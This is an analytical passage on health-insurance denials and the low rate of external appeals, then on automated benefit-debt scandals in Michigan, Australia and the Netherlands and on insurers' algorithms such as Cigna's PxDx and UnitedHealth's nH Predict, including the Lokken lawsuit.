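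Marketplace insurers denied about 85 million in-network claims. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of those denials and took at least 5,881 disputes to external review, or about one for every 14,500 denials. This ratio somewhat understates how often patients used external review for medical disputes, because many of the denials concerned duplicate bills, missing information or excluded services. Medical necessity accounted for only 5 percent of the reasons insurers gave. If it also accounted for 5 percent of denied claims, which the data cannot confirm, there was still only one external appeal for about every 700 such denials.

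Nobody can do this calculation for most working-age Americans. The Affordable Care Act requires employer plans to disclose their denials too, but KFF reports that the federal government has not put that requirement into effect.

California publishes the results of its external reviews in unusual detail. In 2024 DMHC resolved 3,477 cases that qualified for review. Independent reviewers overturned the plan's decision in 51 percent and upheld it in 27 percent. In the other 22 percent, the plan reversed its own decision after the patient filed. About 2,500 people therefore got the care or payment they wanted, out of some 30 million members of the plans DMHC regulates.

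In the state's workers' compensation system, reviewers issued 152,351 decisions in 2025 and overturned only 10.2 percent of the treatment denials, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *DIR, DWC releases Independent Medical Review (IMR) report for 2025* (2026). The overturn rate for health plans is five times as high, but that probably overstates how much more often they err, because injured workers and their doctors seem to appeal so readily that many weak cases reach the reviewers. Those reviewers also rely mainly on state treatment guidelines that an insurer can check before it refuses treatment.

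Overturn rates also vary by treatment and state. In a four-state study cited by KFF, external reviewers reversed almost half of all denials but only 30 percent of those for certain cancer genetic tests, and rates differed widely between states.

### Why few people appeal

Many insured people don't know they can appeal a denial to someone outside their insurer. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40 percent of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, 51 percent weren't sure, and 9 percent thought they had no such right. Among people with marketplace plans, 34 percent believed they had this right.

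Others have good reasons not to appeal. Some denials are correct, some bills are small, and a doctor can often suggest another treatment or send in a corrected claim. But an appeal also takes work that a sick person may not be able to do. Elisabeth Benjamin, a patient advocate in New York, told Eldeib that her group sometimes goes through thousands of pages of medical records to write an appeal. Another advocate said that insurers can be aggressive with denials because "they don't expect people to come back."

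The number of patients still appealing also falls at each step. Marketplace patients took only about 4 percent of their lost internal appeals to external review. In California, DMHC closed 5,204 requests for review in 2024, but a third never reached a decision on the merits. Some patients hadn't first complained to their plan or didn't answer requests for information, while others withdrew or weren't eligible.

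The physician Gerald Grumet called this kind of obstacle "rationing through inconvenience" in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1989. He argued that payers could hold down spending with procedures that wore out patients and doctors, without openly refusing much care.

Later research supports the idea that inconvenience reduces use. Brot-Goldberg, Burn and colleagues (2023), in *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, studied low-income people whom Medicare had randomly assigned to drug plans. When a plan required prior authorization for a drug, its members used that drug 26.8 percent less. About half of those who went without it took a related drug instead, and the rest took none. The requirements saved $96 per person a year in drug spending and created about $10 in paperwork costs. The savings came from refusals as well as from people who never asked for authorization, and they don't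 show whether patients were worse off.

It is doubtful that inconvenient medical appeals screen out the people who need them least, because illness itself makes paperwork harder. Economists' argument for such obstacles works only if the people who need something most are also the most willing to put up with trouble to get it. Evidence from disability benefits also points the other way. In *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), Deshpande and Li studied the closure of local government offices that helped people apply. Applications in the surrounding areas fell by 10 percent, but the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16 percent. The closures had therefore put off many people who would have qualified, especially those with little education.

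California may have a similar inequality. More than half of the members DMHC protects are in government-sponsored plans, mostly in Medi-Cal, the state's Medicaid program. Yet Medi-Cal patients accounted for only 9.3 percent of the external reviews it resolved. They can also ask for a separate state hearing, so the low share doesn't prove that they give up more easily.

A low number of appeals can also mean that disputes end earlier. Kaiser Permanente had 0.36 external reviews per 10,000 California members in 2024, compared with 5.61 at Blue Shield of California. Reviewers overturned 24 percent of the Kaiser medical necessity decisions they reviewed, compared with 66 percent at Blue Shield. Kaiser runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors, so its doctors may agree with its standards or learn what it will approve. Its patients may get fewer bad denials, or they may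 never hear of a treatment that another doctor would have requested. We can't tell which from the number of appeals.

### Whether external review changes decisions that nobody appeals

External review could still do a lot of good if it led insurers to make better decisions. An insurer that keeps losing cases about the same treatment might start approving it for everyone. California publishes every decision without the patient's name, which lets doctors and regulators look for patterns.

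The best evidence for such an effect is the 22 percent of California cases in which the plan reversed itself after the patient filed. Patients normally have to complain to the plan first, so in most of these cases the plan had already had a chance to reconsider. It may have looked more carefully because an outside decision was possible, but some patients probably also sent better evidence when they filed. These reversals also helped only people who had appealed.

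External review puts little financial pressure on insurers. In a hypothetical case, an insurer refuses to cover a $5,000 treatment for 100 people who need it, and one of them wins an external review. The insurer pays the $5,000 it owed that person anyway, plus perhaps $500 for the reviewer, and avoids paying $495,000 for the other 99. The review reduces that saving only by the reviewer's fee, though lost customers and later medical bills may reduce it further.

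A California bill, SB 363, would have changed this calculation. According to the California Assembly Committee on Health's *SB 363* (2025), the bill would fine a plan with at least ten reviews a year if more than half of them, in either medical or behavioral care, ended in a reversal. Each reversal above that threshold would count as a separate violation. Fines would start at $25,000 and reach at least $500,000 from the third violation on. In the invented example, a single $500,000 fine would wipe out all the insurer's savings.

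Supporters said that high overturn rates showed plans were refusing appropriate care. The plans replied that equally qualified doctors often disagree, and that a difference of opinion doesn't deserve a fine. That argument is reasonable for individual close cases but less convincing for a plan that loses most of its reviews year after year. The bill's formula has another weakness, because the overturn rate depends on who appeals. A plan that rarely refuses care could exceed the limit if only its few clear mistakes reached the reviewers. The Senate passed the bill, but the Assembly's appropriations committee postponed a hearing on it in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB363* (2025). The bill was still in that committee in July 2026.

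California's totals show no obvious sign that plans are learning from their losses. Patients got what they had asked for in 72 percent of 2,838 cases in 2023 and 73 percent of 3,477 cases in 2024. Two years are too few to show much, and plans could be improving even if the overturn rate stays steady. If they began approving the clearest cases, those cases would no longer reach review, and patients could still win the remaining disputes at the same rate.

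The number of denials would be a better test, but California doesn't require plans to report it. SB 363 would have required that too. Without those reports, outsiders can't tell whether a plan that loses a review starts approving more care or only covers the patient who won and keeps refusing other patients.

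## Automated benefit decisions in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands, 2013 to 2023

By May 2017 an Australian tribunal had ruled against a government agency about 29 times, finding that averaging a person's annual income could not establish a welfare debt, according to Murphy's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The agency did not challenge those rulings in court, but it kept demanding money from other people on the same basis until November 2019.

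In the 2010s, three government programs wrongly accused large numbers of people of owing money: Australia's Robodebt scheme, Michigan's system for finding unemployment fraud, and the Dutch tax office's campaign against fraud in childcare benefits. People on these benefits had no profession to argue for them as doctors had argued for patients in the 1990s, so the three cases give some idea of how much doctors mattered.

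### Michigan's search for unemployment fraud

Michigan began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to judge unemployment claims in October 2013. When the records on a claim conflicted, the software could open a case, send the claimant a questionnaire, determine that the claimant had been overpaid, and impose a fraud penalty, as the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) explained to auditors.

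Many of the conflicts came from averaging. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter and then loses her job. Averaged over the quarter, her wages come to $500 a week, so she seems to have worked during the eight weeks for which she truthfully reported no pay. Until August 2015, the system could turn such a discrepancy into a finding of fraud without an employee deciding the case.

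MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state reviewed some of them and found that the system had been wrong 93 percent of the time, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). By May 2017 the agency had reexamined 14,454 of the roughly 28,000 cases in a later review and overturned 6,872, or 47.5 percent, as it reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Averaging accounted for 72 percent of the reversals. The error rate may have been lower in this group because staff had handled part of the work.

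Both figures only approximate the share of accused people who were innocent. The U.S. Department of Labor had disallowed averaging, so the agency cleared people unless their employers supplied weekly wage figures, which many were slow to do. Some of the people it cleared may have been working. But these reviews covered whole groups of cases, so they are better evidence than appeals.

The state auditor found that in 2014 many people accused of fraud missed the deadline to appeal because the agency had not properly notified them, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Only 8 percent of the fraud findings that people did appeal were upheld.

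The automatic decisions lasted about 22 months. Claimants' lawyers and the auditor exposed much of what had gone wrong, and Sander Levin, a Democratic congressman from Michigan, called for a review of every automatic finding. By August 2017 the state was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency (2017). The state fought a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, until the Michigan Supreme Court let the case go ahead in 2022, and then agreed to pay another $20 million. Trained staff now decide whether a claimant committed fraud. In December 2023 the Unemployment Insurance Agency was still planning to replace the old software, according to its statement on that month's audit.

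### How Robodebt turned a year's income into a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on the same kind of arithmetic. The Department of Human Services took a person's annual earnings from tax records, divided them evenly over the year's fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. But the law based benefits on what someone actually earned in each fortnight.

Here is an invented case with simplified benefit rules. A man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or 13 fortnights. He then loses his job and spends the other 13 on a benefit of A$550, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$100. He reports no earnings, which is true, and receives the full amount. His tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, so the system assumes that he earned A$1,000 every fortnight. On that income, his benefit would have been

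550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$100

The system concludes that the government overpaid him by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and demands A$5,850. He owes nothing.

These errors tend to favor the government because people claim benefits when they earn least, and averaging moves wages from higher-earning months into those months. Peter Whiteford, who analyzed the method for the later public inquiry, gives the example of students, whose academic year does not match the tax year, in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. According to the law magazine LSJ, the department had used averaging before, but seldom, and usually with the person's agreement and other supporting evidence.

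Before demanding money, the system sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct the income figures. It treated anyone who could not explain the difference as having earned the average, and many people struggled to find payslips from years earlier. The government could then take the money from tax refunds, later benefits or bank accounts. Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* (2026) reports that Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother, lost A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017.

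In all, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The averaged debts had no legal basis, but when the department recalculated some of the debts from payslips and bank statements, it found that those people owed at least as much as it had collected.

By the end of 2016, the scheme was under heavy public criticism. The department paused it in January 2017, then resumed it after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, found in April that it complied with the law. In September 2019, the government's own Solicitor-General advised that it did not. Two months later, nearly three years after the public outcry, the government conceded a test case brought by Deanna Amato and stopped raising debts based on averaging alone.

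### What Australian officials knew

In 2021 Murphy approved a A$112 million settlement, on top of the refunds the government had already promised. He thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable. But he saw little evidence that they had known it was unlawful, and he wrote that a "stuff-up" is usually a more likely explanation than a conspiracy.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, then published thousands of documents, many of them new to the claimants' lawyers. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, had warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said that the plan would need new legislation. The version that went to Cabinet the next month omitted averaging and falsely said that the way officials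 assessed income would not change. Beach's 2026 judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* recounts these events from the commission's report.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four others of corruption, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet. The Royal Commission, however, had found that Morrison failed to make an obvious inquiry and so allowed Cabinet to be misled. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because a criminal court could not have used their key admissions.

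The new evidence also reopened the settlement. In June 2026 Beach approved up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation. Most eligible people can choose either a fixed payment or an individual assessment of their losses. The fixed payment is A$1,000 or A$1,750, depending on whether the government wrongly kept their money. The individual assessment allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. About 125,000 people had registered.

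SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure matches the sum of the two settlements and all the canceled debts, including about A$1 billion in debts that the government had never collected. Even so, ministers had expected a package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt, and it cost money instead.

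### The Dutch all-or-nothing rule

In the Netherlands the damage came from a repayment rule. The government gave parents an allowance towards their childcare bill and expected them to pay the rest. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share, the tax office could reclaim the whole allowance.

Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year and the allowance is €10,000. The mother should pay the remaining €2,000 but has receipts for only €1,500 of it. A rule that reduced the allowance in proportion to the documented cost would reclaim about €417. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she must repay the full €10,000. Actual demands could be far larger. In an April 2024 debate in the Dutch House of Representatives, a member of an inquiry committee gave the example of a letter demanding €125,000 at short notice.

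The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Software scored applications for risk, and officials investigated those it selected. DutchNews.nl had earlier reported that the tax office also treated dual nationality as a risk factor and admitted in 2020 to singling out 11,000 people for extra scrutiny. That discrimination helped determine whom officials investigated, but fair selection would still have led to ruinous repayment demands over small mistakes. An error rate like Michigan's would not capture this harm, because officials were often applying the rule as they and the judges understood it.

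One group of parents lost their allowances in 2014, and their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, spent years contesting the decisions. The national ombudsman criticized the tax office's treatment of these parents in 2017. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, then pursued the case. The country's highest administrative court, which had upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years, abandoned it in October 2019.

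A parliamentary committee published its findings as *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), and the cabinet resigned the next month. The government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000. A second inquiry held 40 hearings on how this could have happened and published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and law"), in 2024. Its chair, Michiel van Nispen, said that all three branches of the state had been blind and that some of the harm could not be repaired.

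One proposed reform would make such demands much less likely. The government planned to pay childcare providers directly from 2025, reimbursing 96 percent of costs whatever the parents earned, but later postponed the change. Researchers expected the reform to raise costs sharply for low-income households, according to Utrecht University's *House of Representatives asks UU researchers for advice on childcare allowance*.

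### Whether the systems did what their operators wanted

The Dutch case was mainly a failure of social alignment, because the tax office's methods served the goal that politicians had set. Ministers and parliament wanted a hard line on fraud, officials applied a severe rule, and judges upheld it. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, advised her superiors that the office had wronged one group of parents and should compensate them. They did not follow her advice, so ignorance cannot explain what happened later.

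Michigan's system looks more like a malfunction, or a failure of direct alignment. An agency that wants to catch fraud has little use for software that is usually wrong, and Michigan's agency stopped the automatic decisions itself. But false findings also brought in repayments and penalties, so the state had less reason to look for errors than if they had cost it money. This classification is tentative because the error counts do not show what senior officials knew.

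Whether Robodebt was a failure of direct alignment depends on who counts as the operator. It was one for Cabinet, which approved a proposal that concealed the central method and so got a different scheme from the one described to it. People caused that failure, and the software worked as designed. The scheme did, however, do what officials under pressure to find savings wanted. The distinction matters less from early 2017, when, in the Royal Commission's view, the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent. Ministers kept it going for almost three more years, and by then the failure was mainly one of social alignment.

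### How these cases differed from managed care

| | Managed care in the 1990s | Michigan | Australia | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main advocates** | Doctors | Claimants' lawyers, a congressman | Welfare groups, lawyers, some public servants | A lawyer, journalists, two members of parliament |
| **What the affected person saw** | A denial, or nothing if the doctor never asked | A fraud finding, often without proper notice | A letter about income, then a debt | A demand for the whole allowance |
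| **What ended or curbed the practice** | Insurers' retreat under pressure from customers and lawmakers | The agency's own decision | A legal challenge that the government conceded | A change of course by the highest administrative court |
| **Main remedy** | Rules for future decisions | Refunds, a settlement and decisions by staff | Refunds and compensation | Compensation |

Benefit recipients had advocates, but governments found them easier to ignore. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement on the Royal Commission's report lists victims, public servants, community organizations and legal experts among those whose warnings ministers dismissed. Being accused of cheating also made recipients less credible, so they had to prove their honesty before they could get the sympathy that a patient refused an operation receives. The Royal Commission found that Alan Tudge, the minister for human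 services, had used information about recipients in the media in a way that discouraged criticism, and called this an abuse of power.

Benefit claimants had no doctors on their side, and they also could not switch to a competing government, whereas insurers in the 1990s worried about losing customers. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of the doctors. All three programs are also known because someone eventually exposed them, so they cannot show how often similar systems escape notice.

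The harm was easier to document than in managed care. A doctor who stops requesting scans leaves no record, but each of these agencies had a list of the people it had accused and what it had taken from them. Recipients saw only their own cases and could easily assume they had made a mistake. They learned how many others had received the same letter only through an audit, a class action or a parliamentary inquiry.

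Independent bodies did not reliably stop the harm either. Australia's Ombudsman cleared Robodebt after an official had misled him, the tribunal's rulings helped only the people who had appealed, and Dutch judges enforced the rule for years before dropping it. Courts became effective when a ruling, or the prospect of one, applied to everyone affected.

Benefit recipients mostly won money, whereas American managed care patients won rules about future decisions, and ERISA kept most of those with employer coverage from collecting damages for past ones. One reason is that a wrongly collected debt has an exact amount, while a patient who went without treatment must prove what it would have done for her. The refunds also required no new theory of harm, since the governments were returning money they had no right to keep.

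Lasting rules are harder to find, but some exist. Australia's Robodebt Royal Commission (2023) made 57 recommendations, and by 2026 the government had carried out those on Cabinet proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman. The memory of the scandal may also restrain agencies. In November 2026 Australia's treasurer confirmed a pause in tax office letters about employers' unpaid pension contributions after reports compared the letters to Robodebt (Tse, 2026, *ATO claps back at 'Robodebt' allegations*). But employers are better placed to object than people on benefits.

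## Algorithms in coverage decisions and the evidence against them, 2019 to 2026

Michigan's software could accuse someone of fraud without an employee deciding the case. Large American health insurers say their systems can't refuse care that way, and many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Lawsuits and investigations since 2023 have therefore focused on whether the people who sign denials really make the decision.

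Two systems have drawn much of the criticism. Cigna's PxDx is a list of the procedures the company accepts for each diagnosis. nH Predict, from UnitedHealth's naviHealth unit, forecasts how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital.

### How Cigna's doctors rejected claims in batches

PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis," deals with bills for care the patient has already had, typically a few hundred dollars each. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, described the process in March 2023 from company documents and interviews with former employees:

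1. A doctor's bill gives the procedure and the patient's diagnosis.
2. The software checks whether Cigna's list accepts that procedure for that diagnosis.
3. If it does, Cigna can pay automatically. If it doesn't, the software marks the claim for denial.
4. A Cigna medical director signs a batch of these denials electronically. Each patient gets a letter with the doctor's signature, calling the care medically unnecessary.

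The software applied the rule, and a doctor signed the denials. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50 of them. Over two months in 2022, the company's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed.

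Former employees said the doctors never opened the files, so the 1.2 seconds does not mean they were skimming them. The count of denials can't be converted to a denial rate because ProPublica could not determine how many claims the system approved.

One of the claims Dopke denied was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer ruled for him seven months after the test.

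Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete." It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. It denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. It also pointed out that PxDx did not stop anyone from getting care, because the review came afterward. That is true of the test already done, but a patient who has had to pay $350 for one test may skip the next.

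Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who developed PxDx, confirmed that no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims. He defended the list as a cheap way to identify unnecessary or even harmful care, and said reviewing each claim by hand would only add to the cost of medicine.

Cigna wanted the system because ordinary review was expensive. Former executives said that an ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so the company had been paying many small bills without looking at them. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to deny about 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid and to save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial, which would not have covered the cost of an ordinary review. UnitedHealth had given up most prior authorization in 1999, when people still had to read the requests, partly because of a similar comparison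 of costs and savings.

Cigna added the nerve test despite predicting "a negative customer experience." In another document, it estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. The company had considered the effects on its customers and gone ahead, so PxDx seems to have been directly aligned with Cigna's goals. It is less clear whether PxDx harmed patients overall, because some of the nerve tests may have been useless and nobody has published a count of how many were.

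### How nH Predict forecasts a patient's stay

nH Predict concerns post-acute care, which patients receive in a nursing home, in a rehabilitation hospital or at home after a hospital stay. A Medicare Advantage insurer has a strong financial interest in this choice because the government pays it a fixed amount per member. In 2022 an average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare about $14,650, while 30 days of home health visits cost about $1,907. These figures come from the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the staff of the Democratic majority.

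The subcommittee's documents and the court record in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth show roughly how the system works:

1. While the patient is still in the hospital, a naviHealth care coordinator runs nH Predict.
2. The software estimates how many days of care she will need, based on the experience of similar patients.
3. She enters a nursing home, and coordinators make recommendations about her care.
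4. When naviHealth concludes that coverage should end, it sends her a notice of Medicare non-coverage. She can appeal, pay for further care herself, or leave.

The dispute is about how much the forecast influences the decision to send that notice. UnitedHealth says that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions and that physicians serving as medical directors deny coverage. The health news site STAT reported that the company set performance goals that pushed employees to follow the algorithm's recommendations closely.

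In one case, nH Predict projected that a patient who entered a nursing home in June 2019 would need 16.6 days of care. The patient's lawyer said that naviHealth refused further coverage on the 17th day. The timing is suspicious, but one case can't show whether a reviewer followed the forecast or reached the same conclusion independently.

Even an accurate forecast would make a bad cutoff. Suppose five similar patients need 10, 14, 17, 20 and 24 days in a nursing home. The average is 17, so a forecast of 17 days helps in planning how many beds the group will need. But if the insurer stops paying for everyone after day 17, two patients lose three and seven days of necessary care. Reviewers in the 1980s had the same problem when they used tables of past hospital stays to set limits. The harm depends on how easily a patient can get more days than the forecast, and that depends on the instructions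 and incentives the insurer gives its staff.

### The Senate's figures on denied care

The subcommittee obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare (UnitedHealth's insurance business), Humana and CVS, which owns Aetna. The three companies together cover nearly 60 percent of Medicare Advantage members. The table shows the percentage of admission requests they initially denied for each kind of facility. Long-term acute care hospitals treat patients who need extended hospital care.

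| Insurer and facility | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UnitedHealthcare** | | | | |
| Skilled nursing facility | 1.4 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 12.6 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 43.6 | 41.8 | 55.4 | 71.4 |
| Long-term acute care hospital | 53.7 | 50.9 | 69.2 | 83.7 |
| **Humana** | | | | |
| Skilled nursing facility | 7.1 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 55.4 | 42.3 | 49.5 | 51.3 |
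| Long-term acute care hospital | 57.3 | 39.9 | 49.5 | 61.4 |
| **CVS** | | | | |
| Skilled nursing facility | 18.8 | 19.0 | 18.0 | 19.7 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 39.3 | 37.9 | 45.9 | 48.1 |
| Long-term acute care hospital | 61.7 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 72.5 |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate changed the most, rising from 8.7 percent in 2019 to 22.7 percent in 2022 for all three kinds of facility combined. Over the same period, its denial rate for all prior authorization requests rose only from 7.3 to 7.6 percent. Regulators collected only the overall figure, so they could not have seen the jump in facility denials.

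CVS's denial rate rose much less, but the company required approval for 57.5 percent more post-acute requests in 2022 than in 2019, while its enrollment grew by roughly 40 percent. Based on the rates in the table, the number of denials rose by about 70 percent.

The subcommittee emphasized that Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54 percent between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions that stressed the cost of these hospitals. But Humana had relaxed some of its requirements during the pandemic, which probably made the 2020 rate unusually low. The 2022 rate was only about four percentage points higher than the 2019 rate.

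A higher denial rate also doesn't prove that patients were worse off. Some studies found that Medicare Advantage members used less post-acute care than people in traditional Medicare and did as well or better on measures such as staying out of the hospital. Most of that research used data from 2018 or before, so it can't show whether the later increase in denials was harmless.

### How much of the increase software explains

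UnitedHealthcare began using the nH Predict software in July 2019, and naviHealth took over its post-acute care in 2021. The denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019. Other evidence suggests that the software was not the main cause of this increase, although the timing makes it an obvious possible cause.

In a declaration in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, naviHealth denied that nH Predict is used for rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals. UnitedHealthcare's denial rates for those facilities also rose steeply. By the table's figures, it issued about 52,000 more post-acute denials in 2022 than in 2019, and those facilities accounted for about 40 percent of the increase. Humana had contracted with naviHealth since 2017, yet it denied a slightly smaller share of nursing home requests in 2022 than in 2019.

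The table also counts refusals to admit patients, while the main complaint about nH Predict is that it cuts stays short. A January 2022 naviHealth presentation did describe coordinators using the algorithm to determine the best placement for a hospitalized patient. UnitedHealthcare told the Senate subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided on admissions.

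Another UnitedHealthcare tool has a better-documented link to denials. In early 2021 the company tested a model that approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to its staff. Committee minutes reported faster reviews and "an increase in adverse determination rate," because the process found evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. The staff may have been correcting earlier mistakes, or the software may have made them more willing to deny requests. It is unclear from the minutes which happened, but they show that a system limited to approvals can still lead people to deny more.

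CVS's tests show how an insurer's own costs can determine how readily it lets such a system approve requests. In 2019 the company tested a model for automatically approving hospital and nursing home admissions. CVS counted an approval as a "mistake" if its staff thought they should have refused the request.

| Setting | "Mistake" rate | Net result for CVS |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize savings | 1.5% | Saves about $3.6 million |
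| Maximize automatic approvals | 2.1% | Loses more than $400,000 |

CVS weighed the staff time it would save against the cost of the extra care. By the subcommittee's account, the calculation did not include harm to patients whom reviewers might wrongly refuse. The insurer in the earlier invented example set its threshold the same way. CVS then focused on the setting that saved more money, though it said it also kept trying to approve more cases automatically. It did not use the model until May 2023, and then only for skilled nursing facilities.

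CVS saved far more from denials than it expected to save by automating approvals. In October 2022 it estimated that automatically approving up to 174,000 admissions would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, or about $76 per admission. Its 225,000 denials had saved $2.5 billion, or about $11,000 per denial. Earlier that year, CVS had put aside a plan to require prior authorization less often because the company would have lost too much of those savings.

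UnitedHealthcare also considered using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal. In December 2022 a working group discussed identifying these cases early, with the stated aim of making the correct decision at the start. That could spare some patients an appeal. But if a company corrected only the denials it expected patients to contest, its overturn rate would fall even if it kept wrongly refusing people who were unlikely to appeal.

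The subcommittee recommended that Medicare collect denial figures for each type of service and audit insurers whose denial rates jump. Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who had led the inquiry, later joined Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, in demanding records from the same three insurers (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*).

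### The lawsuit over UnitedHealth's promise

In November 2023 the estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota, alleging that the companies had used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care. The proposed class action could cover thousands of people in 21 states, as Payerchin reported in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (2023).

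Federal Medicare law overrides many state-law claims against Medicare Advantage insurers, an obstacle much like the one ERISA creates for people in employer plans. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the claims in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* for that reason, but he let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts continue.

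Those two claims survived because UnitedHealth had told its members in coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. Tunheim could ask whether the company had kept that promise without asking whether Medicare's rules entitled a patient to more days in a nursing home. He later confirmed that the claims covered only breaches of those documents.

This gives patients a narrow way into court. An insurer could avoid similar claims by promising less, unless the law requires a clinician to decide. The judge also has not ruled on what the promise means. If a doctor approves every denial but almost always follows the forecast, UnitedHealth can argue that the doctor decided, and the plaintiffs can argue that the software did.

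UnitedHealth wanted to begin with whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' own cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused to limit the evidence to that question. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on March 9, sets out what the company must hand over.

| UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|
| Documents on the purpose, design and use of nH Predict | Its source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
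| Savings it expected in post-acute care from buying naviHealth | Its overall revenue and profits |
| Evaluation, pay and discipline records for care coordinators and medical directors | Disciplinary records for all other naviHealth employees |
| Records of government investigations into its use of AI for post-acute claims | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |
| Its AI review board's oversight of nH Predict | |

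The staff records may matter most. If UnitedHealth rewarded coordinators for ending stays on the forecast date, or disciplined them for missing it, a doctor's signature at the end would mean much less. Without the code and data, though, the plaintiffs will find it harder to test how accurate the forecasts were.

Elkins cited the Senate report as confirming that UnitedHealth's post-acute denial rate more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing made UnitedHealth's earlier records relevant, but the report did not establish that the software caused the increase.

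The plaintiffs also say that members overpaid for their coverage because they did not get the clinician review UnitedHealth had promised. Under this theory, they could seek the difference in value between the promised plan and the actual one without proving that each denial was medically wrong. In August 2026, UnitedHealth asked to add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs replied on August 17, in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), that the company had known about the overpayment claim since 2023 and had waited too long.

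The case against UnitedHealth should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), issued in May, gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them represent a class. UnitedHealth's response is due on March 4, 2027, and the plaintiffs' reply on April 5.

### What the 90 percent error rate measures

The complaint's best-known allegation is that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate. The plaintiffs took that figure from the share of appealed denials that the insurer or a federal administrative judge reversed, so it leaves out every patient who did not appeal.

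The 90 percent reversal rate also doesn't measure how accurately nH Predict forecasts. A reversal doesn't show whether the forecast was too low by one day or by twenty, or whether the reviewer used it at all. The rate isn't far above the norm, either. By KFF's count, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed about 81 percent of the prior authorization denials that patients appealed in 2024, and those denials covered many kinds of care.

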